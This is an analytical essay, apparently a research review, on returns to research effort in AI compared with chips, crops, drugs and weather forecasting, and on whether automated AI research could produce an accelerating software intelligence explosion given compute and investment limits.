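Erdil and colleagues measured research in four kinds of software by counting the people who published papers on each. They had only one long-run figure for progress in each field, so they started with a wide 90% range for r, from 0.03 to 37, and calculated how much that figure narrowed it. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, later made estimates for three areas of AI. The table gives results from both.

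| Field | Estimated by | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
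| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Chess has by far the best data, and its two estimates of r differ enough to cast doubt on those for other fields. Volunteers who improve the Stockfish program test each proposed change, and Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests a day as the research input. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. A statistical model fitted to 255 data points gives 0.83. Division is reliable only when both series have grown steadily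 for a long time. In computer vision the two methods agree almost exactly, but the statistical model had only one data point, so its estimate could hardly have differed.

The estimate of r depends even more on which measure of research input is used. Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Research and engineering staff across the AI industry have grown by about 23% a year, which would make r about 4. Staff at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, which makes r 1.07. If the compute used for experiments also counts as research input, the input grows about 3.2-fold a year and r falls to 0.8.

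Research productivity in AI is falling on any of these counts. If efficiency improves at a constant rate while staff grow by 23% a year, it falls by 19% a year. If staff grow as fast as they have at the leading companies, it falls by more than half each year. These falls may partly reflect crowding rather than ideas getting harder to find. Erdil and colleagues assumed that β was above zero in the fields with one data point, so those estimates cannot be used to test whether new methods are getting harder to find. The chess data can be used for this, and they give a β of 0.48 with a standard error of 0.07.

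### After a breakthrough

In the equation behind r, research gets harder as a technology improves, whatever researchers work on. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that progress also depends on how many different things researchers try. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and treated each noun in the abstracts as an idea. A noun joins the active stock when it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and leaves it after three years of failing that test.

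New nouns became more common after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and again after the transformer in 2017, but both surges faded. Each time, the active stock of nouns rose towards a higher ceiling and then fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. The stock has begun to bend downward again since large language models took off in 2022, though Lu and colleagues consider that period too short for a firm conclusion.

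They blame researchers crowding into the same topics. Their measure of how unevenly attention in papers is spread across keywords, which runs from 0 to 1, stayed flat for decades and then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. Of 918,862 recorded moves by researchers between areas of computer science, 54% were into AI. They found the same cycle in structural biology after cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging molecules, and after AlphaFold.

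Counting nouns is a poor way to measure how many ideas a field has. "Attention" and "diffusion" were common words long before they named AI methods, so the count can miss some of the field's best ideas. It can also include names of products and data sets. Researchers may stop mentioning a method because everyone uses it, which makes a successful idea look abandoned. The count gives equal weight to a method that cuts compute tenfold and a passing fashion.

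Two other features of the study weaken the claim that stronger breakthroughs exhaust themselves faster. Only two cycles are complete, and the data come from a December 2025 database snapshot. If the database was slow to add recent papers, fewer nouns would pass the two-year test near the end of the record.

Efficiency has not followed the same cycle. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, while the stock of nouns was supposedly running out. Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to many small changes that add up. Lu and colleagues could still be right about the next breakthrough, because for decades only a minority of researchers worked on the neural networks behind today's AI. Their evidence on where researchers moved supports that concern more directly than their evidence on nouns does.

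### When a technology supplies its own researchers

Companies that wanted faster progress in chips or corn had to hire more people. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). An AI developer may not face this limit, because if its AI systems can do research, it gains researchers whenever those systems become cheaper to run.

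Suppose AI systems do all AI research and the developer buys no more chips. Each doubling of efficiency, A, lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort, S, rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of S in the idea production function gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as the technology improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Since r is λ divided by β, the threshold is r = 1, where each doubling of research produces one doubling of efficiency, just enough to double research again. Growth then continues at a constant rate without new staff or chips.

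Chan and colleagues work through an example with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after nine doublings, which would take about 17 months. With a λ of 0.8 and a β of 1, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, and nine doublings would take more than six years.

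A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Since researchers duplicate some of each other's work, the rate should less than double. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but λ affects how quickly it does. With r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and nearly four years if λ is 0.5.

Chips had an r of about 5, far above the threshold, yet chip progress never accelerated out of control. Better chips did not replace chip engineers, so companies had to keep hiring more engineers. Faster computers improved chip-design software, but the β of 0.2 already includes that help because the economists counted researchers without adjusting for the quality of their tools. Even with better tools, a fixed number of engineers would have made slower and slower percentage gains.

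Suppose chips had replaced engineers, so that each doubling of density also doubled research effort. The exponent would have been 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and each doubling would have taken 57% as long as the one before. If the first doubling had taken two years, the second would have taken about 14 months and the third about eight. Under the equation, infinitely many doublings would have occurred in less than five years. Physical limits rule that out, and Chan and colleagues expect r for AI to fall below 1 eventually for the same reason.

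The r for chips is also not directly comparable with the r that matters here, because the chip figure counts all research spending, including equipment. An AI developer with a fixed stock of chips can increase only labour, which Chan and colleagues point out lowers r.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

The calculation above treats any number of weak researchers as a match for a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model of October 2026 instead divides AI research into tasks and separates two ways in which AI can improve:

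- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is the research output that AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Doing such a task better also counts as efficiency.

The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of work on one holds back the whole project. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily one task can make up for another, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Gains from efficiency therefore reach a limit unless capability also grows, and gains from capability alone are limited too, because they spread the same AI workforce over more tasks.

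In this model, progress sustains itself only if both returns exceed 1. Each return is the rate of growth in AI divided by the rate of growth in the leading companies' staff, which doubled 1.24 times a year. Efficiency doubled about 1.33 times a year, so its return is about 1.07.

The return on capability takes more steps, starting from METR's time horizon:

1. The time horizon has doubled about 2.8 times a year since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software, which gives about 1.3 doublings.
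2. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
3. As that work shrinks, the ceiling on research output rises, doubling about 4.3 times a year.
4. Dividing by the growth in staff gives a return of 3.45.

The 95% ranges are 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, so either return could be below the 1 needed for progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that drew each input at random from its plausible range. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1 and progress kept accelerating. Only the capability return exceeded 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of such an acceleration, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

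The uncertainty comes mainly from how fast efficiency is growing. Tadepalli combines four estimates, giving half the weight to the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on a science exam. That estimate alone would put the return on efficiency at 1.36, while Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 9% a year would put it at about 0.1. Sustained acceleration occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

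The estimate for capability is less certain than it looks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks behind the 60% figure took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last months. Nobody has measured how easily one research task can make up for another, so the value used comes from models of the wider economy. Other assumptions could push the result the other way. The model assumes that AI never automates every research task, and that there is no extra gain if AI becomes better than any person at choosing what to study.

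### Experiments need computing power

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. An idea for a better training method is of little use until someone tests it, so a large number of AI researchers might end up waiting for chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could already generate enough text each day to match the output of about 20 million researchers (with a range of 2 million to 200 million), if its models had expert ability at today's running costs. Those AI researchers and their experiments would have to share a fixed supply of chips.

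Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to that change by using far more compute per researcher, the two inputs are good substitutes. If they keep the proportions fixed, adding more of one input is useless without more of the other.

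The elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is the percentage change in their ratio when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is above 1, extra labour can keep research growing on fixed compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58 when they treated all research compute alike.

They then assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, so each experiment costs more as those models grow. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but not statistically different from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would produce no extra progress.

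The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in their data. The second calculation also uses training compute to explain a ratio calculated from training compute, so part of its close fit is automatic.

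Eth and Davidson, in the summary of *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, which could keep speeding up research. This holds if experiments stay the same size. If they have to grow with the largest models, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for both in the same proportion, and a developer who uses the savings to train a larger model can run no more experiments than before.

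Much therefore depends on whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. Scaling laws show that some results carry over. But a test on a small model could have missed most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to depend on scale. Time may also be a limit, because the largest training runs can take three months or more and extra researchers do not shorten them.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

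AI systems do much more of the work at AI companies than they did two years ago. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

These shares do not measure how much faster research became. If the 26% roughly matches the share of tasks AI can do, Tadepalli's central assumption implies that even unlimited AI labour would multiply research output by at most about 2.2. Some early results were much smaller. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, cut the time to train a language model by 1%. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people solve in hours or days.

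Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI progress to sustain itself, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Using reported gains in engineers' output, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. OpenAI's best score rose by eight points between April and December 2025. At 9% a point, that would about double research productivity, but self-sustaining progress would require it to triple.

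This result is compatible with Tadepalli's 49%. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution is large enough today, while Tadepalli's condition describes what happens in the long run if AI keeps taking over tasks at its recent pace. They also find that the return per point has been rising, so it could reach 15% in the near future.

Both calculations rely on rough public data. Cunningham and colleagues would most like AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research budgets among people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

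## Is AI unusual? The cases on one scale

Chips, corn, drugs, weather forecasts and the American economy kept improving while their inputs multiplied, and AI has done the same. The table compares these cases. The last column gives r, the number of times a technology doubles when research effort doubles. It is blank where the output has no natural percentage growth rate or the input is not research.

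| Case | Input | Growth of input per year | Doubling time of input | Output | Course of output | Years sustained | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Research effort | 7% | 10 years | Transistors per chip | Exponential | 43 | 5 |
| Corn | Research effort, seeds and crop protection | 4% | 17 years | Yield per acre | Linear | 40 | 0.2 |
| New drugs | Research effort | 5% | 14 years | Approvals per year | Roughly constant flow | 44 | |
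| Heart disease | Published papers | 4% | 18 years | Years of life saved per year | Constant flow | 43 | |
| Weather forecasts | Computing power at ECMWF | 48% | 1.8 years | Days of useful forecast | Linear | 44 | |
| American economy | Research effort | 4% | 16 years | Total factor productivity | Exponential, slowing | About 75 | 0.3 |
| AI training | Training compute | 300% | 6 months | Loss | Falls about 7% a year under the 2020 formula | About 10 | |
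| AI training | Training compute | 300% | 6 months | Time horizon | Exponential | About 7 | |
| AI algorithms | Research staff | 23% to 140% | 3.3 years to 10 months | Algorithmic efficiency | Exponential | About 7 | 4 to 1 |

The doubling times assume steady growth over each period. For corn, r is the inverse of Bloom and colleagues' β estimate of 4.5. Dividing the doublings of yield by the doublings of research gives an r of about 0.4. Their estimate implies a lower r because it also reflects the slowdown in yield growth over those 40 years. In each range for AI algorithms, the first figure is based on research staff across the whole industry and the second only on staff at the leading companies.

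### Shape and speed

AI's need for ever more computing power follows a common pattern. Every input in the table grew exponentially, but the outputs grew in different ways. Transistor counts and productivity grew by a percentage each year, corn yields and forecast range grew by a fixed amount, and drug approvals grew little.

AI training compute has grown much faster than the research inputs in any of the older cases. Chip research effort doubled a little over four times in 43 years, while training compute doubles that many times in about two years. Over the past decade, training compute has doubled roughly 20 times, a millionfold increase. Twenty doublings would take two centuries at the pace of chip research, and about 36 years at the pace of ECMWF, the European weather centre, whose input grew fastest among the older cases.

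Part of the gap exists because the chip figures measure the number of people and the AI figures measure the number of arithmetic operations. Genewein and colleagues split the growth of training compute into a yearly increase of about 1.5-fold in computing per dollar and about 2.5-fold in hardware spending. Only the spending resembles a research budget. If skilled wages rise by 3 or 4% a year, dividing the spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, gives an input that grows about 2.4-fold a year. This input doubles every nine or ten months, about 13 times as fast as chip research did.

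Another adjustment gives a similar result. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, uses a model in which compute doubles every six months but quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research. Research capacity then doubles once a year, ten times as fast as in chips. The quadrupling rule is an assumption, and the gap would be narrower still if doubling the pace took more than four times the compute.

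Genewein and colleagues also compare AI with chips, and they see AI's speed as an advantage. Chip makers took four decades to expand research 18-fold, and each new researcher takes years to train. A developer whose AI systems could do research might run 18 times as many of them within hours by taking chips away from other work, or within weeks by installing more chips. If the developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year, then after a little more than a year the larger number of AI researchers would take up the same share of it as the original number did.

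Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that some of that tenfold growth comes from extra spending. Without the 2.5-fold yearly rise in spending, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year, and the wait would be about two years. They also accept that AIs doing research would have to run experiments, which adding more copies would not necessarily speed up.

### Research or production

The table mixes two kinds of input. Bloom and colleagues count the effort that goes into designing a better chip, but not the cost of manufacturing it. Training a larger model with known methods resembles manufacturing in one respect, because it applies more machine time to an existing design. The table's last row covers the work of finding better methods.

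In another respect, a training run resembles research. The developer trains a model once and copies it for every customer, so the cost of training, like the cost of designing a chip, does not depend on how many people use the result. Neither label fits exactly, and the comparison between AI and chips gives different answers depending on which label is used.

On the production side, AI training costs still grow much faster than chip factory costs. Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors, Moore's Law, and Rock's Law* (2025) describes chip factories that cost tens of billions of dollars each, money that companies must commit years before they can be sure of demand. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of a factory doubles about every four years, but the rise from around $1 billion in the mid-1990s to around $20 billion by the early 2020s implies a doubling about every six years. The cost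 of the largest AI training run has doubled every nine or ten months since 2016.

However, chips lose most of their lead over AI in returns when production is the input, as a rough calculation shows. Flamm's figures for chip making's share of American GDP, combined with a roughly 18-fold rise in nominal GDP, imply that spending on chips grew by about 16% a year between 1958 and 1997. *Measuring Moore's Law* puts the fall in the cost of a transistor at 20 to 30% a year, so the number of transistors made must have grown by 45 to 66% a year.

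At that pace, cumulative production doubles every 1.4 to 1.9 years, and cost halves 0.6 to 0.7 times with each doubling. In the same industry, transistor count doubles about five times for each doubling of research. The calculation substitutes American output for the world's and treats all semiconductor sales as transistors, but neither simplification could explain a gap that large.

Weather forecasting is the closer parallel to AI training, since its input is also computing power. Each extra day of useful forecast takes 50 to 100 times as much computing. That return is poor by the standards of chip research, yet ECMWF sustained it for four decades. But almost all of ECMWF's extra computing came from cheaper chips, while most of AI's comes from higher spending.

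Progress in AI algorithms comes from research, so it can be compared directly with progress in chips. Bloom and colleagues found an r of 5 for the whole chip industry (5 doublings of transistor count for each doubling of research) and 2.5 for Intel alone. Tadepalli's figures for AI algorithms are about 4 for the whole industry and about 1 for the leading companies. In both fields the narrow count gives a much lower return because it compares the research of a few fast-growing firms with progress that also depended on others. On either count, the return is somewhat lower for AI algorithms than for chips, but far above the 0.3 for the American economy.

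They may do worse than that. Bloom and colleagues measured research by spending, which includes equipment, but these AI counts include only staff. When Tadepalli adds the compute that the leading companies use for experiments, r falls to 0.8. Nobody has yet combined an industry-wide staff count with the cost of experiments, which would be the closest match to the chip figure. For publicly traded American companies, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 1.1 using sales growth, 0.9 using stock-market value and 1.8 using employment. These correspond to an r between about 0.6 and 1.1, so the lower AI estimates look similar to those for ordinary companies.

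*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) suggests that the choice between research and production may matter less for AI than for chips. It compares a simple economic model of AI research with the scaling laws for training and finds that they have the same form and similar exponents. It treats this match as evidence for the economic model, and describes Moore's law as the main driver of AI progress. But it says economists need better estimates of how much compute goes into AI research, and without them the match is hard to test.

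### How the units decide the ranking

Even after the input is chosen, the result depends on how output is measured. The next table compares how many times each output doubles, or halves where lower is better, when its input doubles.

| Output | Input | Doublings of output per doubling of input |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Research effort | 5.2 |
| Transistors per square millimetre | Research effort | 3.7 |
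| AI time horizon | Training compute | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| Transistors per dollar | Transistors made so far | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Corn yield | Research effort | 0.4 |
| AI loss | Training compute | 0.05 |

Measured by loss, AI has the lowest returns in the table, about an eighth of those for corn. Measured by time horizon, its returns are two to four times those for corn, and also higher than those for chips when production is the input. Both rows use the same compute and models from the same companies.

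The ranking changes because a doubling is a different-sized step on each scale, and a single halving of the loss could correspond to many doublings of the time horizon. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute. If each brought 0.9 doublings of the time horizon, the horizon would double 18 times, and a model that can now do one-hour tasks could do tasks that take about 260,000 hours, or 130 years of full-time work. The trend is unlikely to hold that far, and better algorithms produced part of it.

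In general, if one measure equals another raised to some power, it doubles that many times whenever the other doubles once. If transistors are half as wide, four times as many fit on the same area, so density doubles twice. Measured by width, chips would improve by only about 1.8 halvings for each doubling of research, instead of 3.7 doublings of density. The rule also allows absurd results. Ord's accuracy, which is one divided by the loss, doubles 0.05 times with each doubling of compute. Accuracy raised to the hundredth power would double five times, which would put AI level with chips.

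The right power cannot be calculated. Corn is the easiest case, because doubling the yield always feeds twice as many animals. Transistor counts are further from what buyers want. After 2004 they kept rising, but clock speeds stalled and each processor hardly got faster. Loss is even further from what buyers want, since nobody buys a low loss for its own sake.

The time horizon is closer to something people would pay for, but converting it into money requires another assumption. The simplest, described by a reader in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, is that people earn a constant hourly wage. A task twice as long is then worth exactly twice as much, so doubling the horizon justifies at most a doubling of compute costs. The reader considers this simplification implausible.

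Even on that assumption, AI's recent record is not bad. The horizon has doubled between 1.7 and 3 times a year, while spending on hardware has grown 2.5-fold a year, or about 1.3 doublings. But in the same thread, Ord thinks METR's horizons may keep rising partly because developers use more compute on each answer. The test doesn't account for that compute, so if he is right, some of the gain comes from an input that the table leaves out.

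### Rising inputs as proof of failure

Ord's essay for Forethought treats exponentially rising inputs for linear gains as a warning sign. A reader in the discussion thread asked whether compute scaling was "kind of the opposite of Moore's law". The two do differ in the size of the return, but chip research and chip production also grew exponentially.

Steady gains from ever more research cannot prove that a field is failing. American life expectancy rose by about 1.8 years per decade while medical research grew exponentially. In 1970 a critic could have called medicine a brute-force method on Ord's grounds, yet Americans gained another seven or eight years of life over the next four decades. Whether the research was worthwhile depends on what it cost and how much people value those years, and the shape of the curve shows neither. Ord doesn't claim otherwise, and he allows that real-world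 effects may grow much faster than technical measures of quality.

The AI researcher François Chollet uses the same pattern to argue against the idea of runaway machine intelligence. In his essay *The Singularity is not coming*, he argues that science has progressed linearly even though its researchers and computing power have grown exponentially and each discovery helps the next. For example, he says that nobody understood physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940.

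This is weaker evidence than a corn yield. Understanding has no unit of measurement, so nobody can show that progress in it was linear, and Chollet offers the claim as a general impression. The argument also supports a narrower conclusion than some critics of scaling want. It counts against runaway acceleration, but not against continued progress.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander goes furthest in the other direction, arguing on his blog Slate Star Codex that constant progress from exponentially rising inputs should be the null hypothesis, or what people expect unless evidence shows otherwise. An alchemist discovered phosphorus in the 1670s by studying urine. Researchers needed a specially made isotope of calcium and theorists around the world to make a few atoms of element 117, which lasted milliseconds. Alexander thinks nobody should be surprised that the later discovery took more people.

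A reader's reply, *Constant growth rates in response to exponentially increasing inputs*, objects that examples like this show only that inputs grow faster than results. The true relationship might be quadratic, so that doubling the result takes four times the input. The reply also gives a simple model in which knowledge has a fixed maximum and each hour of work closes the same fraction of the remaining distance. An equal gain takes twice as much work halfway to the maximum as it did at the start, and ten times as much at 90%.

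Where there is a maximum, as with AI scores on any one exam, the work needed for each gain eventually rises without limit, so growing inputs cannot keep progress steady forever. Under a power law, such as the one relating transistor counts to research, each doubling of the result multiplies the input needed by the same factor. Alexander's hypothesis fits corn yields, forecast range and life expectancy well. Chips did better than he would predict if "constant progress" means adding the same number of transistors each year, and about as he would predict if it means growing by the same percentage each year.

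### Rising inputs as proof of success

Defenders of scaling make the opposite mistake when they treat the growing inputs behind Moore's law as settling the matter, because rising inputs have accompanied both the best records and some of the most disappointing ones. Drug research also grew ninefold, yet approvals per effective researcher fell sharply. Bloom and colleagues suggest the speed of airplanes as another case where progress may be slow because research quickly runs into diminishing returns. Rising inputs in AI therefore cannot show which kind of record it will have.

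Chips are also an unusually favorable precedent. People remember Moore's law because it lasted, and it lasted partly because the industry had to double its research only a little over four times to multiply transistor counts three million-fold.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace how Moore's law became a model for predictions about AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the exponential improvement of microchips as a template for technology in general. He accepts that any single technology eventually levels off, but argues that a faster-improving successor always takes over, so the overall trend continues. Fisher and Severini consider disagreements about the course of technology more philosophical than technical, which makes them hard to settle with data about any one technology.

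They also describe a much earlier forecast of this kind. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration, and he later predicted that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. But coal was an input that mattered for the heat and motion it produced. Tonnes of coal did not measure progress, just as the number of arithmetic operations does not measure progress in AI.

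*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* uses the precedent more carefully. It accepts for the sake of argument that returns to compute are only logarithmic and that AI investment stops growing as a share of GDP. It still predicts a total increase of roughly tenfold every 1.6 years, and therefore immense gains in capability. Under the 2020 formula, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%. Whether the gains would be immense depends on how much capability an 11% cut brings, which is the same problem of units.

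Lu thinks the precedent helps AI only if engineers keep doubling efficiency, and he compares trends by converting each into doublings per year. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, which is 0.75 doublings a year. The price of matching GPT-3.5's exam performance fell 280-fold over two years, which is about 4.1 doublings a year. He warns that the two are not directly comparable, since the first concerns training for a fixed task and the second concerns the price of using a finished model.

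His formula can also estimate how much AI would improve at the pace of Moore's law without growing budgets. Suppose a developer spends the same resources every year, efficiency doubles every two years, and the part of the loss above the floor follows Lu's exponent of 0.063. After ten years, that part would have fallen by about 25%, compared with about 58% if compute grew fourfold every year, as it has in AI.

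## What decades of sustained growth imply for AI

Research productivity in chips, crops and medicine fell for decades, yet all three kept improving because research inputs kept growing. Rising costs alone therefore don't prove that AI will soon stall. This history is less useful for predicting how long AI can keep its present speed, because research inputs in the older fields mostly grew by a few percent a year, while AI's grow several-fold each year.

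### The argument from precedent

Jason Crawford argues in *Draft for comment* that ideas get harder to find as a field advances, but people also get better at finding them, because there are more researchers with better tools, from spreadsheets to space telescopes. Growth depends on the balance between the two, so harder ideas do not by themselves bring stagnation. If that difficulty were the only influence, progress would have been fastest in prehistory, when all the easy discoveries were still available. Growth has instead sped up over the long run. Paul Romer calculated that if incomes had grown by 2% a year since the year 1000, people then would have lived on a hundredth of a cent a year.

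Holden Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, starts from the same model and expects stagnation unless the number of people trying to have ideas keeps growing fast enough. Population growth can supply those people. Better access to education and research careers, especially in poor countries, can also increase their number, but only until everyone has a fair chance to become a researcher. In the long run, avoiding stagnation requires a growing population or something with a similar effect, such as advanced AI.

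Crawford and Karnofsky disagree mainly about research inputs. Crawford points out that if research takes a fixed share of workers and income, its inputs grow exponentially for as long as the population and the economy do. He accepts that world population growth has been slowing for over 50 years and will eventually limit the number of researchers.

### What kept the inputs growing

Education supplied many of the extra researchers. About 6% of American adults aged 25 and over had a bachelor's degree in 1950, and about 38% had one in 2022. The adult population also grew, so the number of graduates rose about 16-fold, or nearly 4% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that American research effort grew at a similar rate, 4.3% a year. About two-thirds of the growth in graduates came from the rising share of adults with degrees. That share can rise at most another 2.6-fold before reaching 100%, which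 would take about 40 years at the old pace.

Roughly half of the growth in spending on chips between 1958 and 1997 came from growth and inflation in the American economy, and the rest came from chip making's rising share of that economy. That share was nearly 0.8% by 1997, and worldwide chip sales in 2025 were 0.7% of world output. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the share has not risen much since the 1990s.

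Some fields relied on cheaper tools. Weather forecasters, for example, could multiply their computing power mostly because chips got cheaper.

AI draws on all three sources, but its speed comes mostly from a rising share of the world's spending. Crawford's fixed share of a growing economy can support growing inputs indefinitely, but a share cannot keep rising forever.

### How many years of growth are left

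Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts this year's AI investment at about $1 trillion, and two other methods gave almost the same total. More than half of all the money invested in AI since 2022 therefore falls in 2026. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion in 2026 and $158.4 trillion in 2031, which is growth of 4.6% a year. On these figures, AI investment is about 0.8% of world output. (Goldman Sachs gives 0.9%.)

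The growth rate of the largest cloud companies' capital spending depends on the period. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $241 billion in 2024 and $777 billion in 2026. That is growth of 41% a year over six years and 80% a year over the last two. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $31 billion a decade ago and $359 billion in 2025, which is growth of about 28% a year.

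Individual training runs are much smaller. Dror Poleg uses Epoch AI's data in *The price of the frontier* to show that the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Costs have therefore roughly doubled each year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (range 2.0 to 3.1), and Epoch AI now estimates 3.5-fold growth a year since 2020.

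The table gives the first year in which AI investment and the cost of a training run would each pass 1% and 5% of world output, starting from $1 trillion and $500 million respectively in 2026.

| Spending | Growth per year | Passes 1% | Passes 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment | 80% | 2027 | 2030 |
| AI investment | 41% | 2027 | 2033 |
| AI investment | 28% | 2028 | 2036 |
| Largest training run | 3.5-fold | 2033 | 2034 |
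| Largest training run | 2.4-fold | 2036 | 2038 |
| Largest training run | 2-fold | 2039 | 2041 |

Investment passes 1% of world output by 2028 at any of these rates. In 2030, 5% of world output would be about $7.6 trillion. That is twice the share that the world spends on its armed forces. According to Goldman Sachs, investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2 to 5% of GDP. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok, 2026) gives peaks of 1.2% for American telecoms in 2000, just before a collapse, and 6.6% for housing in 2005. These are shares of national economies, so 5% of world output would be a far larger undertaking.

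The dates for training runs are unrealistic because a developer has to buy the chips before the run, which uses them for only a few months of their working lives. A run costing 1% of world output would therefore require investment of considerably more than 1% of world output, so total investment would reach its limit first.

Training runs could still grow for some years after total investment levels off, because the largest one costs only about 0.05% of a year's AI investment. If investment settled at $1.2 trillion a year and one developer could put a tenth of it into a single run, the cost of the largest run could keep growing 2.4-fold a year for about six years. The actual room for growth is smaller, since developers also need chips for experiments and customers.

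### Limits before 2030

Money is already getting tighter. Charles Fitzgerald reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion for the year. Their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell 70% to $62 billion over the latest twelve months, and it was negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Google and Meta. Another year of 80% growth in capital spending would require nearly $600 billion more, so most of it would have to come from new revenue, borrowing or shareholders.

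None of the four companies plans to stop. Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending will likely reach $1 trillion in 2027, and Google has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Vanguard's chart of analysts' forecasts shows spending of $1.1 to $1.2 trillion in every year from 2027 to 2030, which would end the rapid growth almost immediately. Such forecasts deserve caution, because the companies raised their own plans for 2026 by at least $80 billion between January and October.

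Level spending would also buy less growth over time. Google expects its servers to last six years, so an increasing share of each year's purchases would replace worn-out machines.

The second limit is the supply of chips. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* notes that Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could have paid for the previous three years of capital spending at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. So there is money for more chip factories, but a factory takes years to build, and its owner loses heavily if demand falls before it opens. The essay also examines OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's wish to produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, which would each year add equipment that draws about a tenth of average American electricity use.

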